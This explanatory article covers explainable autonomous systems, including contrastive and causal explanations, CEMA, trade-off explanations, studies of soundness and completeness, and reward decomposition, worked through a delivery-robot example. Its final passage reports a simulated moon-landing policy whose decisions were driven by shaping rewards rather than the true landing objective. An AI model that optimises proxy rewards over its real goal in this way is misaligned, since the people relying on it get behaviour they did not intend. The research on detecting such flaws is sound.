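# Concise explanations of autonomous systems' decisions, during operation and afterwards, and their use in revising the systems' rules

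## What it is for an autonomous system to explain a decision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, and software agents that book travel or edit code. Because no one reviews each choice first, people often learn of a bad one only from its result, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus. An explanation of a decision is an account of why the system did one thing rather than another. People may be able to use it to step in while the system is still acting, and afterwards they can use it to look for whatever produced the decision and change it.

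Definitions of autonomy differ in breadth. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the IEEE, the engineers' association, that covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying amounts of human intervention. That includes loan recommenders and face-recognition software, which produce a judgement for somebody else to act on. A narrower definition, which requires the system to act as well as decide, excludes them unless their output takes effect with no person in between.

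A decision is the choice of one action from those open to the system at a given moment. A rule is whatever determines that choice in a given kind of situation. Some rules are conditions or thresholds that an engineer wrote. Others are cost weights, instructions in a language model's prompt, or dispositions acquired in training that nobody wrote down. The policy is the whole mapping from situations to actions, whether programmed or learned. Changing a rule therefore changes the policy, often in more situations than the person making the change considered.

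### A delivery robot at a driveway

An invented example helps to keep these terms apart. A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement and comes to a driveway where a car stands with its back to the street. If the robot crosses and the car reverses, they collide. The robot's designers have set the cost of a collision at 100 units and the cost of waiting at 20. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio matters. The robot crosses only if the expected harm of crossing is below the cost of waiting. Writing p for the probability that the car moves, the expected harm is 100 × p, so the robot crosses only if

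100 × p < 20, that is, p < 0.2.

On this occasion the robot's camera picks up a glow at the back of the car that looks like a reversing light. The robot estimates p = 0.26. The expected harm is 26 units, which is more than 20, so the robot stops. But the car was off, and the glow was a reflection. Without the reflection, the estimate would have been 0.06, the expected harm would have been 6 units, and the robot would have crossed.

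The decision here is to stop rather than cross. The rule is the comparison, including its two cost figures, and the estimate of 0.26 is an input to it. The policy covers this driveway and everything else the robot might meet, such as kerbs and dogs. A short explanation could read: "Stopped. Estimated chance that the parked car moves: 26%. Limit: 20%. Main evidence: apparent reversing light." The robot could display that immediately. It could not have mentioned the reflection, because it had mistaken the reflection for a lamp. An explanation can include that mistake only after somebody checks the car or the footage.

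### Logs, predictions and justifications

The robot would also keep a log of camera frames, detector scores, successive values of p and motor commands. The log probably contains most of what goes into the explanation, but nothing in it distinguishes the apparent reversing light from everything else the camera registered in the same second, and a reader who did not know the rule could not tell why 0.26 mattered. A log can also be much longer than an explanation. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an army training game in which a mission of between 30 minutes and two hours left thousands or tens of thousands of event records, while the answers a trainee could get about them ran to a few sentences. Even a huge log can lack the reason for a decision if nobody arranged for it to store the options the system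 rejected or the threshold in force.

The robot's p is a prediction about the car. Explaining why p was 0.26 is a different task from explaining why the robot stopped, which also requires the costs and the comparison. With a waiting cost of 30 units, the robot would have crossed at the same p. People also make predictions about the robot. A neighbour who has watched it stop at that driveway every afternoon can predict the next stop without knowing why it stops. Still, a good explanation should improve such predictions. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, ask that it let a person see which factors caused the action and predict how a change in the situation would have led to different behaviour. Unlike the neighbour, someone who understands the driveway explanation can work out that covering the car's rear lights would have got the robot moving.

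A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision was good, whether or not it describes how the system made the decision. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a paper on the ethics of systems that learn from rewards, quotes a survey article that distinguishes justification from explanation in this way. The delivery company could defend the stop to an impatient customer by saying that pavement robots should give way to cars. That may well be right, but the robot did not compute that reason when it stopped. Conversely, an explanation can be accurate even when the decision has no justification.

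The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a finer distinction, between reasons that favour an action, reasons in the light of which someone acts, and reasons that explain the action. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. The infidelity therefore cannot favour killing her, but the fact that Othello believed in it explains why he did. The robot's case is much the same. Its estimate of 0.26 explains why it stopped, but the reversing light never came on and the car was off, so the car gave it no reason to wait.

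The vocabulary is not settled, and Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, uses "justified" differently. On Langley's definition, an agent shows justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and who says afterwards that a life mattered more than the traffic laws. Such a justification is also an explanation, because the norm must have figured in the choice. Langley rejects plausible stories composed after the fact and requires insight into why the agent acted, a property other researchers call faithfulness. Langley also concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. Taken literally, this strict position would disqualify most systems that run on large neural networks, however well they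 were explained from outside.

### Who asks, and what they can do with the answer

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe defines transparency in terms of the recipient. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of the action or decision, and have a level of abstraction and a form that are meaningful to that person. It treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The working group graded transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps separate levels for each category, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Developers are not listed as beneficiaries because they are the ones who have to comply, but they have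 at least as much use for explanations as the groups that are.

A developer can change any part of the system, so for the driveway stop, a developer would want the explanation to include the detector that took a reflection for a lamp and the two cost figures. Weld and Bansal report a medical case that shows the value of such detail. A model for predicting patients' risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. It scored very well on test data, so the scores did not reveal a problem. But its form let people inspect the contribution of each factor, and the asthma term looked wrong to any physician. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients had been getting timely and aggressive treatment for their lungs. The model would probably have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic patient who had not had that care. An expert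 could repair it by setting the asthma term to zero.

An operator supervises systems while they run, often from a distance, and can release, redirect or stop them. Operators have little time, so they need to know what the system is about to do and which fact that depends on. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistance worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. The prompt was a question rather than an explanation, but it told someone who could have kept the car stopped which fact the decision depended on.

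A record of that exchange helps an investigator because it shows that at least one error was in the human reply. It does not rule out a fault in the car's software, because Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and one mistaken answer in Michigan cannot account for all of them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the US road safety regulator opened a recall query, one of its formal types of investigation, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Investigators need to know the events leading up to an incident and, ideally, the system's internal decision process just before it. Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential for this. With such a record, an investigator can identify which part failed, and a regulator can require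 a change across a whole fleet.

Passengers and bystanders usually have the least control. A passenger can decide whether to wait or ask the car to pull over, and a pedestrian behind a stationary delivery robot can walk round it. For users in general, Winfield and colleagues emphasise learning what to expect. Their example is a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?", so that a vulnerable person gradually learns how it behaves. For bystanders, the draft standard starts with a much more basic requirement, that the system identify itself as autonomous.

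### Where the idea comes from

Medical expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, could already show a doctor how they had reached a diagnosis. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso applied the idea to programs that act, and called it "Explainable AI". Their system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army company commanders. While replaying a finished mission, a trainee could click on a simulated soldier and pick questions from a menu. Van Lent and colleagues noted that as the simulated soldiers' behaviour grew more complex, users could come to feel that their orders made no difference, or could blame the program for their own failures. The system's explanations were limited to the rules behind the soldiers' behaviour. A trainee could learn that a platoon was securing a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but the program held no information on why the steps come in that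 order.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, turned this kind of feature into a general requirement, which they named explainable agency. An agent that pursues complex objectives over an extended time should:

- record the decisions it makes while planning, acting and monitoring its progress;
- summarize its mental and physical activities in terms that people can follow;
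- answer questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

Langley and colleagues hold that an agent should be able to name the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each, and to report its actions at different levels of abstraction. Where events departed from the plan, it should describe how it adapted, what would have been better in hindsight, and what it would have done had things gone differently. It should explain all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. To support such explanations, they call for an episodic memory that stores the states, options and values the agent weighed and its reasons for choosing. An agent that stored only its actions could not report the options it had rejected. They knew of no system that met all the criteria. They proposed judging future systems by people's ratings of the answers and, more objectively,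 by whether people could predict the agent's behaviour better after talking to it.

*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey from the same year, divides up the work differently. Richard Mallah wrote it for a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and its section on monitoring separates three tasks. The first is keeping detailed audit trails, which are protected logs of what an agent encounters, infers and decides, like an aircraft's black box. The second, report sufficiency, is deciding how much of this to pass on so that a person is adequately informed but not overwhelmed. Mallah suggests that it might be enough to report the major factors in a decision and what would have had to be different for another decision, though the right level of detail will vary with the application. Ideally the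 agent would log and report more when the situation is risky or uncertain. The third, causal accounting, is separating the factors that produced a decision from those that merely accompanied it. For example, the delivery robot might stop at driveways mostly in the late afternoon because low sun is shining on rear lamps. A developer who attributed the stops to the hour would fix the wrong thing. Mallah adds that this separation may be impossible when the system's model of the world is too small or badly structured.

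The division is useful because success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a company can have a complete audit trail that nobody has turned into a usable report, or a readable report with the wrong cause in it.

The question now extends to language-model agents, because they too take long sequences of actions, such as calling tools and updating records, without a person approving each one. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that explanations of these agents should address the whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, since success or failure depends on the sequence and not on any single output.

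## What counts as the reason for a decision

Many things had to be true for the delivery robot to stop at the driveway. It had a parcel to deliver, its battery was charged, its camera registered a glow, and its designers had set the penalty for waiting at 20 units. People who ask why it stopped don't want the whole list. Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* to find out what people want from an explanation.

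Miller found that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. Explainers also fit their answers to what the listener already seems to believe. A neighbour who knows the parked car has had a flat battery for a month needs to hear about the glow, because otherwise the stop makes no sense. An operator watching the camera feed can see the glow and may only need to know the limit. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If he is right, a passer-by will find "apparent reversing light" more satisfying than "26%".

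### Fact and foil

Miller takes two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that the person asking has in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the fact occurred rather than the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut, but it is useless to someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do that too.

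The robot's case works in the same way. Suppose it had a third option at the driveway, to turn back and go round the block, with a penalty of 35 units. Waiting has a penalty of 20 and crossing has an expected harm of 26, so it still stops. It stopped rather than cross because it mistook a reflection for a reversing light, which raised the expected harm of crossing from 6 units to 26. It stopped rather than detour because the detour's penalty is 15 units higher than that of waiting. The reflection is not part of the second explanation, since the robot would not have gone round the block with or without it.

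Lipton argues that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than open ones. The six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". A full account of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and the lack of a stinger.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the foil to select which factors an explanation includes. BDI agents are programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, and they store their options as a tree of goals and sub-goals. The algorithm drops any goal that the fact and the foil both serve, and keeps what bears on the point where their branches of the tree diverge. In the worked example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it did this, it gives six factors, including the absence of a colleague whose office also has coffee and a preference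 for kitchen coffee over the shop's. When asked why it did not borrow a colleague's card instead, it gives two factors, that its own card was available and that it prefers using that one.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers, trusted the system more and felt that they understood it better. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse.

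### Actual causes

A foil narrows the question, but the answer still has to name a cause. "Glare causes false stops" is a claim about a type of event. Someone asking about one particular stop needs an actual cause, meaning a specific event that brought about that stop.

Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The reflection meets this test, because without it the robot would have crossed.

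Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, either of which can trigger the brakes. A pedestrian steps out, both sensors detect her, and the car brakes. If either sensor had missed her, the other would still have triggered the brakes. Neither detection therefore passes the but-for test, even though between them they caused the braking.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) analyzes a case with the same structure, in which either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have burned down a forest on its own. Halpern and Judea Pearl's approach starts from a model, which lists variables and gives equations for how each depends on the others. An analyst then applies the but-for test under altered conditions. In the original 2001 version, the analyst may suppose that the radar was off. Braking then depends on the camera's detection, so that detection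 counts as a cause, and the radar's detection counts as one by the same reasoning. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes such a supposition as a mechanism breaking down while outside circumstances stay the same. A further condition limits which suppositions are allowed, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The radar did detect the pedestrian, so the analyst may not suppose it off when testing the other sensor's detection. The smallest change that prevents the braking is to remove both detections, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. If the car had needed both sensors to agree before braking, each detection would have been a cause by itself. The difference matters for repairs, because a developer has to fix both faulty sensors if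 either can trigger a false stop, but only one if the car needs both signals.

Holding variables at their actual values also deals with pre-emption, where one potential cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, then without Suzy's throw the bottle survives, so her throw is the cause. No fact can be held fixed in this way to make Billy's throw a cause. By the same reasoning, a radar that triggers the brakes a tenth of a second before the camera would have is the cause of the braking.

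All these verdicts depend on the model. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a cause. In *Actual Causality Canvas*, Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues found the same dependence when they applied the definition to logs from drone crashes. In one flight, both the module that plans the path and the module that follows it had failed. Their program named the path-following module as the cause of the drone's loss of height because they had included a rule that a failure closer to the drone's physical output pre-empts one further back. The logs did not record the true cause, so they could not tell whether the rule was right.

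A person can also lack the information needed to identify the cause of a decision. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, model an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. A losing bidder who sees only her own bids knows that she was too late, but not how much earlier she had to bid. Publishing everyone's bids would let her work this out, but would reduce the other bidders' privacy. Finkbeiner and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks, before anyone uses a system, whether it will always give the people affected enough information to know the cause. Their prototype handles models with up to several thousand states, which is small for a model of a self-driving car.

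### Why a ranked list of inputs is not an answer

Many explanation tools for machine learning list the inputs to a decision with a weight for each. In AIhub's *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár* (2024), Gyevnár, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, makes up such an explanation: the car changed lanes because features X, Y and Z had importances of 5.2, -3.5 and 15.6. Gyevnár says a passenger can do nothing with this but would find "the vehicle in front of us cut in" useful.

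Rewriting the list in friendlier words would not be enough. In the driveway case, the glow added 0.20 to the robot's estimate and would come first in any ranking, but whether it changed the decision depends on the limit. At a waiting cost of 30 units, the robot would have crossed with or without the glow, and the list would be the same. The top item is also irrelevant to somebody asking about the detour.

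Correlated features, such as the late hour of the robot's stops, make causes harder to identify. An analyst's model that predicts the stops may give the hour a high weight. If the robot's own software never uses the hour, changing its clock would not change any decision, so the hour is not a cause. If the software does use the hour, it may be a cause of the stops even though it has no effect on whether parked cars move. The model's weights look the same in both cases, so someone has to change one thing, hold the rest steady and see whether the decision changes.

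### CEMA: sampling what else could have happened

Gyevnár's own method makes such changes in simulation. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it CEMA, short for Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems. It needs a program that can simulate how traffic might continue from a given moment. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA proceeds as follows:

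1. It rewinds the recorded scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. From there it simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued. The other vehicle may slow down or keep its speed, and the self-driving car may change lanes or stay where it is.
3. It works out what goes together with the lane change across those 100 futures.

In the third step, CEMA looks for two sorts of reason. To find the car's purpose, it compares the futures with a lane change to those without one by their average journey time, acceleration, collisions and whether the car reaches its goal, and puts the largest difference first. To find causes in the surroundings, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from facts about the other vehicles, such as "slower than us" or "decelerating", with separate fits for the time before the lane change and the time from its start onwards. In the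 example, the answers to three successive questions were that changing lanes would shorten the journey, that the other vehicle would be slower, and that it would brake and turn right.

CEMA also ranks weighted features, but its weights concern one named action and come from simulated futures in which the circumstances vary. The weights are still correlations. If the simulated vehicle brakes whenever it is about to turn right, the sample gives little basis for telling which of the two matters. In tests with 20 vehicles on the road and 180 features, most of them irrelevant, CEMA still picked out the same main causes.

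In the first part of the user study, 54 people watched animated driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words, which produced 408 explanations. In the second, 200 other people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scene, they saw ten chosen at random from a pool of five CEMA explanations and the 25 best-rated human ones. Half the time, the survey marked which explanations were CEMA's. The average rating was about 3.3. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey did not mark CEMA's explanations, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

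The result is respectable, but the people who wrote the human explanations had seen only an animation and did not know the planner's costs. Ratings also measure how good an explanation sounds, so they do not guard against rationalization, a plausible account composed without access to the real causes. Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations scored 0.11 points higher than those who answered before. They had also read the human explanations, so the difference cannot be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone. Trust was still low, and several participants indicated that they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously.

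Gyevnar and colleagues translated each passenger's question into code by hand. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) presents AXIS, a system that leaves more of the work to a language model. The model uses a simulator to test what would happen if a vehicle acted differently or were absent, and revises its explanation over several rounds. This process made the explanations more correct for every language model tested.

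### What the rejected plan would have gained and lost

CEMA's sample answers name a goal, such as a shorter journey, but mostly leave out what the car gave up for it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) includes such tradeoffs in the explanation. The robot in the paper drives through a building and tries to limit its travel time, its expected number of collisions and its intrusiveness, meaning how much it disturbs people in private areas. The planner multiplies each by a weight and looks for the route with the lowest total.

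To explain a route, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for a route that does better on it. It adds the improvement as a constraint, gives that objective very little weight and plans again. The result is the best route by the other objectives that still delivers the improvement, if such a route exists. People learn little from alternatives that barely differ from the chosen route, so the designer can require an improvement of a certain size. The program then uses a template to state what the alternative would have gained, what it would have lost, and that the gain was not worth the loss.

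Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives an example with numbers. Corridor A takes 2 minutes, with a 0.05 probability of a collision. Corridor B would take 1 minute, with a probability of 0.2. The robot takes A, and its explanation is that the time saved is not worth the added risk. Write t for the cost of a minute and c for the cost of a collision. The planner preferred A, so

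2t + 0.05c < t + 0.2c, that is, c > 6.67t.

Readers can work out from the explanation that the weights make a collision worse than six minutes and forty seconds of delay. This is only a lower bound, and narrowing it down would take further examples, but people can already disagree with it. A building manager might think nearly seven minutes is far too much if the robot's collisions only nudge cardboard boxes.

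Trade-off explanations therefore let people judge the programmed weights. The delivery robot's explanation would be that crossing would have saved the wait, but at a 26% chance of a collision, which was not worth it. People can then ask what chance would have been worth it, and the answer is anything below 20%. A designer who entered costs of 100 for a collision and 20 for a wait as technical settings may never have noticed that the robot will accept a 19% chance of a collision to avoid a wait. The method needs explicit weights, so it does not work for a learned policy with no separate cost terms.

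Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could use trade-off explanations to tell when a robot's priorities differed from their own. They recruited 106 people online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, to adopt as their own preferences, and judged for three maps whether the robot's route was the best available by that list. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with weights that differed from the list. All participants saw the route and its expected results, and 50 also saw the explanations.

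Participants who saw explanations had 3.8 times the odds of judging correctly. The regression figures imply that, for a typical participant facing a robot with the wrong weights, explanations raised the chance of a correct judgment from about 44% to about 75%. The lower figure is worse than guessing, and Garlan reports that people without explanations tended to agree with the robot. Part of the gain probably came from seeing the alternative routes, which the comparison group did not see. To measure how much, the study would have needed a third group that saw the alternatives without the reasoning.

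### When the foil is wrong

Some researchers go further and hold that every explanation is contrastive, which suggests that a good contrastive answer is all anyone needs. The main difficulty is that people rarely state the foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to show that a true answer can miss the question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, an operator who wonders why the robot is not taking the detour learns nothing from being told about a reversing light.

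Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess the foil, the alternative that someone asking a why-question has in mind. About 50 participants read 15 short scenarios, each with a why-question, and picked the most likely foil. Three other groups of about the same size judged which alternative they expected beforehand, which was closest to what happened, and which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. On the same task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small language models in 6 and 5. All four are older models now, and newer ones may do better.

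A system can avoid guessing the foil by covering every possibility. When the question leaves the foil open, Winikoff's algorithm combines the answers for all valid foils. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats the foil as any plan that would make sense in the person's own understanding of the robot. Both approaches are safe, but they lose some of the brevity that made contrastive answers attractive. Miller also reports a dissenting view from Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some why-questions have no foil. People who ask these questions want an unbroken chain of causes, usually out of curiosity. An accident investigator may well want such a chain too.

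Even with the right foil, a contrastive answer leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Someone who asks why the robot stopped rather than detoured will hear that waiting carries a penalty of 20 units and the detour 35. This answers the question correctly and completely, but it omits the most important mistake. The robot's only reason not to cross was a reflection, and the answer doesn't mention it because stopping and detouring were both ways of not crossing.

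The usual reply is to let the person choose the foil and change it if they wish. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes a planner to which users can submit the movement they expected. If that movement is impossible, for example because the arm would hit a shelf, the program finds the nearest possible one and checks whether the user meant that. It then compares the cost of the user's movement with the cost of its own. Sometimes the user's movement is better and the planner had failed to find it. A second planner in the paper can report that it would have found the expected path with a time budget of 30 seconds instead of 10, which is the most useful answer for a developer and one that comparing costs would not have produced.

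Garlan's group turns a user's "Why not...?" question into a constraint, plans again with it, and explains the consequences. The user can then refine the question. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a version of this technique that does not depend on the kind of task. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) presents a method for policies learned from rewards. The user describes an alternative policy, and the method simulates both policies and reports where their results differ.

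Choosing a foil takes time and some idea of what else the system could have done, which a developer has and a passenger in a braking car does not. People can also choose only the foils they think of, so at the driveway they learn about the reflection only if someone thinks to ask why the robot did not cross.

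## How short an explanation can be

The four words "Stopped: apparent reversing light" may satisfy a neighbour who wonders why the delivery robot is standing at the driveway. An operator deciding whether to release the robot also needs the estimate and the limit, because an estimate of 26% is close to the 20% limit, while 90% would be far above it. A developer needs the detector's data as well.

An explanation is concise if it contains the least information that lets a given reader do a given task, so the same text can be too long for the neighbour and too short for the developer. Using fewer words doesn't necessarily make an explanation more concise. "p .26 > .20, rev lt" is shorter than a sentence with the same facts, but it contains just as much information and most people couldn't read it. Weld and Bansal take their standard from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of quantity is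 that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, but it is hard to find out how much a reader needs.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be shorter because it leaves things out or because it simplifies them. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these with two terms from logic, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers what determined the decision. Omitting the cost of waiting from the robot's explanation makes it less complete, but every remaining statement is still true. The simplification "The robot stops whenever it detects a reversing light" is unsound, because the robot crosses if its estimate stays below the limit.

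Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in explanations of a music recommender's choices. The program found artists popular with listeners of similar taste, then chose songs by those artists by a vote among 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs each, studied explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had picked each song. To lower soundness, the researchers described a single tree trained to imitate the 100, and in the least sound version this tree used only one feature of the music, such as loudness. To lower completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out the program's confidence and a diagram of the whole process.

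The researchers expected a middling version to work best, but most people who received it scored near the bottom for understanding. The group whose explanations were highly sound and highly complete had three of the top four scores. Explanations with high soundness but low completeness produced some of the worst scores. People with simplified but complete explanations had the second-highest average and found the effort most worthwhile, but this group also gave the three lowest ratings for trust. One person in the group could not see why the program kept going back to loudness and ignoring everything else. This suspicion was justified because the program did use other features.

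Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers should give up some soundness first if readers won't tolerate a full explanation. The evidence is weak, since the study had 17 participants in four groups and used no statistical tests. The advice is also poor for developers who want to repair a system, because trusting an unsound explanation may lead them to try to fix a rule the system does not have, whereas trusting an incomplete one may lead them to miss a cause.

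Even true explanations can mislead by what they omit. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a full list of its inputs. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that one counters the wrong inferences people draw from the other. At the driveway, "stopped: apparent reversing light" could lead readers to infer that the robot stops for every reversing light. Adding a second line, "crosses if the estimated chance of movement is below 20%", would prevent this.

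### Terse answers for experts

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tried a similar comparison on autonomous underwater vehicles, whose operators depend on limited and often unreliable communications. An expert watched recordings of missions and described what the vehicles were doing, and the researchers turned this commentary into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator types "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?", the program compares the tree with the data it has received and returns the reasons that fit, each marked as high, medium or low confidence.

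The study compared three styles of answer:

- several possible reasons in detail, for example that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, or is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres;
- only the likeliest reason, in the same detail;
- several possible reasons in few words, for example that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth.

Twenty-one people who worked on software for such vehicles, seven for each style, watched three recorded missions. They rated how much the explanations helped them understand on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.9 for terse lists, 5.3 for detailed lists and 5.0 for single reasons. The advantage of the terse lists was statistically significant, but the differences in trust and satisfaction were not. These ratings are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the participants could predict what a vehicle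 would do.

In one mission, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. To people who had seen only one reason, the program seemed to change its mind, while the others had seen both possibilities from the start. This supports listing the possible reasons when a system is unsure which is correct, but it offers little evidence about how many factors to list when several jointly produced a decision.

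The results of Kulesza and colleagues and of Chiyah Garcia and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Kulesza and colleagues found distrust of a one-feature tree that gave a false picture of the recommender. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also classify their terse lists as low in soundness, but a statement such as "the vehicle is taking a GPS fix" is true and omits only a purpose that an expert already knows. Experts can do without detail they could supply themselves, but a novice might have needed the longer version.

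### The fewest reasons that settle a choice

A more exact definition of "just enough" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Many such programs learn a value for each action, called a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action now. A single number of this kind gives no reasons. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the program learn a separate value for each type of reward, so that the values add up:

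Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where s is the situation, a the action and c runs over the types of reward. Subtracting the values for one action from those for another gives a list of advantages and disadvantages. This method is called reward decomposition.

When the list is long, Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action combined. The program finds this set by adding up the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages.

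Suppose the delivery robot's 20-unit penalty for waiting consists of 15 for lateness, 3 for battery use and 2 for blocking the pavement. The table compares stopping with crossing in the actual case and in a variant. In the variant, the estimated chance that the car moves is only 16%, but the designers have added penalties for alarming people in parked cars and for wheel wear on the sloping kerb.

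| Effect of stopping instead of crossing | Original case | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | +26 | +16 |
| Alarm to people in the car | none | +9 |
| Wheel wear | none | +1 |
| Lateness | −15 | −15 |
| Battery use | −3 | −3 |
| Blocking the pavement | −2 | −2 |

In the original case, the disadvantages come to 20. Collision risk alone is worth 26, so it is a sufficient explanation. In the variant, collision risk is worth only 16 and would not have stopped the robot by itself. Adding the alarm brings the total to 25, which is more than 20, so the explanation needs both reasons but can leave out the wheel wear.

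The full definition also includes some disadvantages, to show why the explanation needs all the advantages it gives. The program removes the smallest advantage from the chosen set and finds the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. In the variant, removing possible alarm leaves only collision risk, worth 16. Lateness alone, at 15, is not enough to outweigh it, but lateness and battery use together come to 18. Lateness and blocking, at 17, would also be enough, but the method prefers the larger sum. The explanation is then that the robot stopped because of collision risk and possible alarm, and that collision risk alone would not have outweighed the delay and the battery use. In the original case, the same procedure identifies lateness as the main disadvantage.

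The number of reasons depends on how the designers divided the rewards. If they had split the collision risk of 26 into 13 for damage and 13 for injury, the original case would need two reasons for the same decision. The method also requires a program that has learned a separate value for each reward, and these values must describe what the program will actually do. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an earlier training method fails to meet this requirement because it learns each value as if the program would pursue only that reward. In a small grid world, a program trained this way stood just below a treasure and kept pushing against a wall. Its values included gold from elsewhere on the map, which it never went to fetch.

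Even a very short explanation can reveal a problem if the values are accurate. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had added shaping rewards, which guide learning but are not the real goal. Close to the landing pad, a program's decisions should depend mostly on avoiding a crash. Yet the minimal explanation for firing the main engine contained speed and distance from the pad, which were both shaping rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same at other points in the landing, and the true objective had hardly any influence on the program's decisions.

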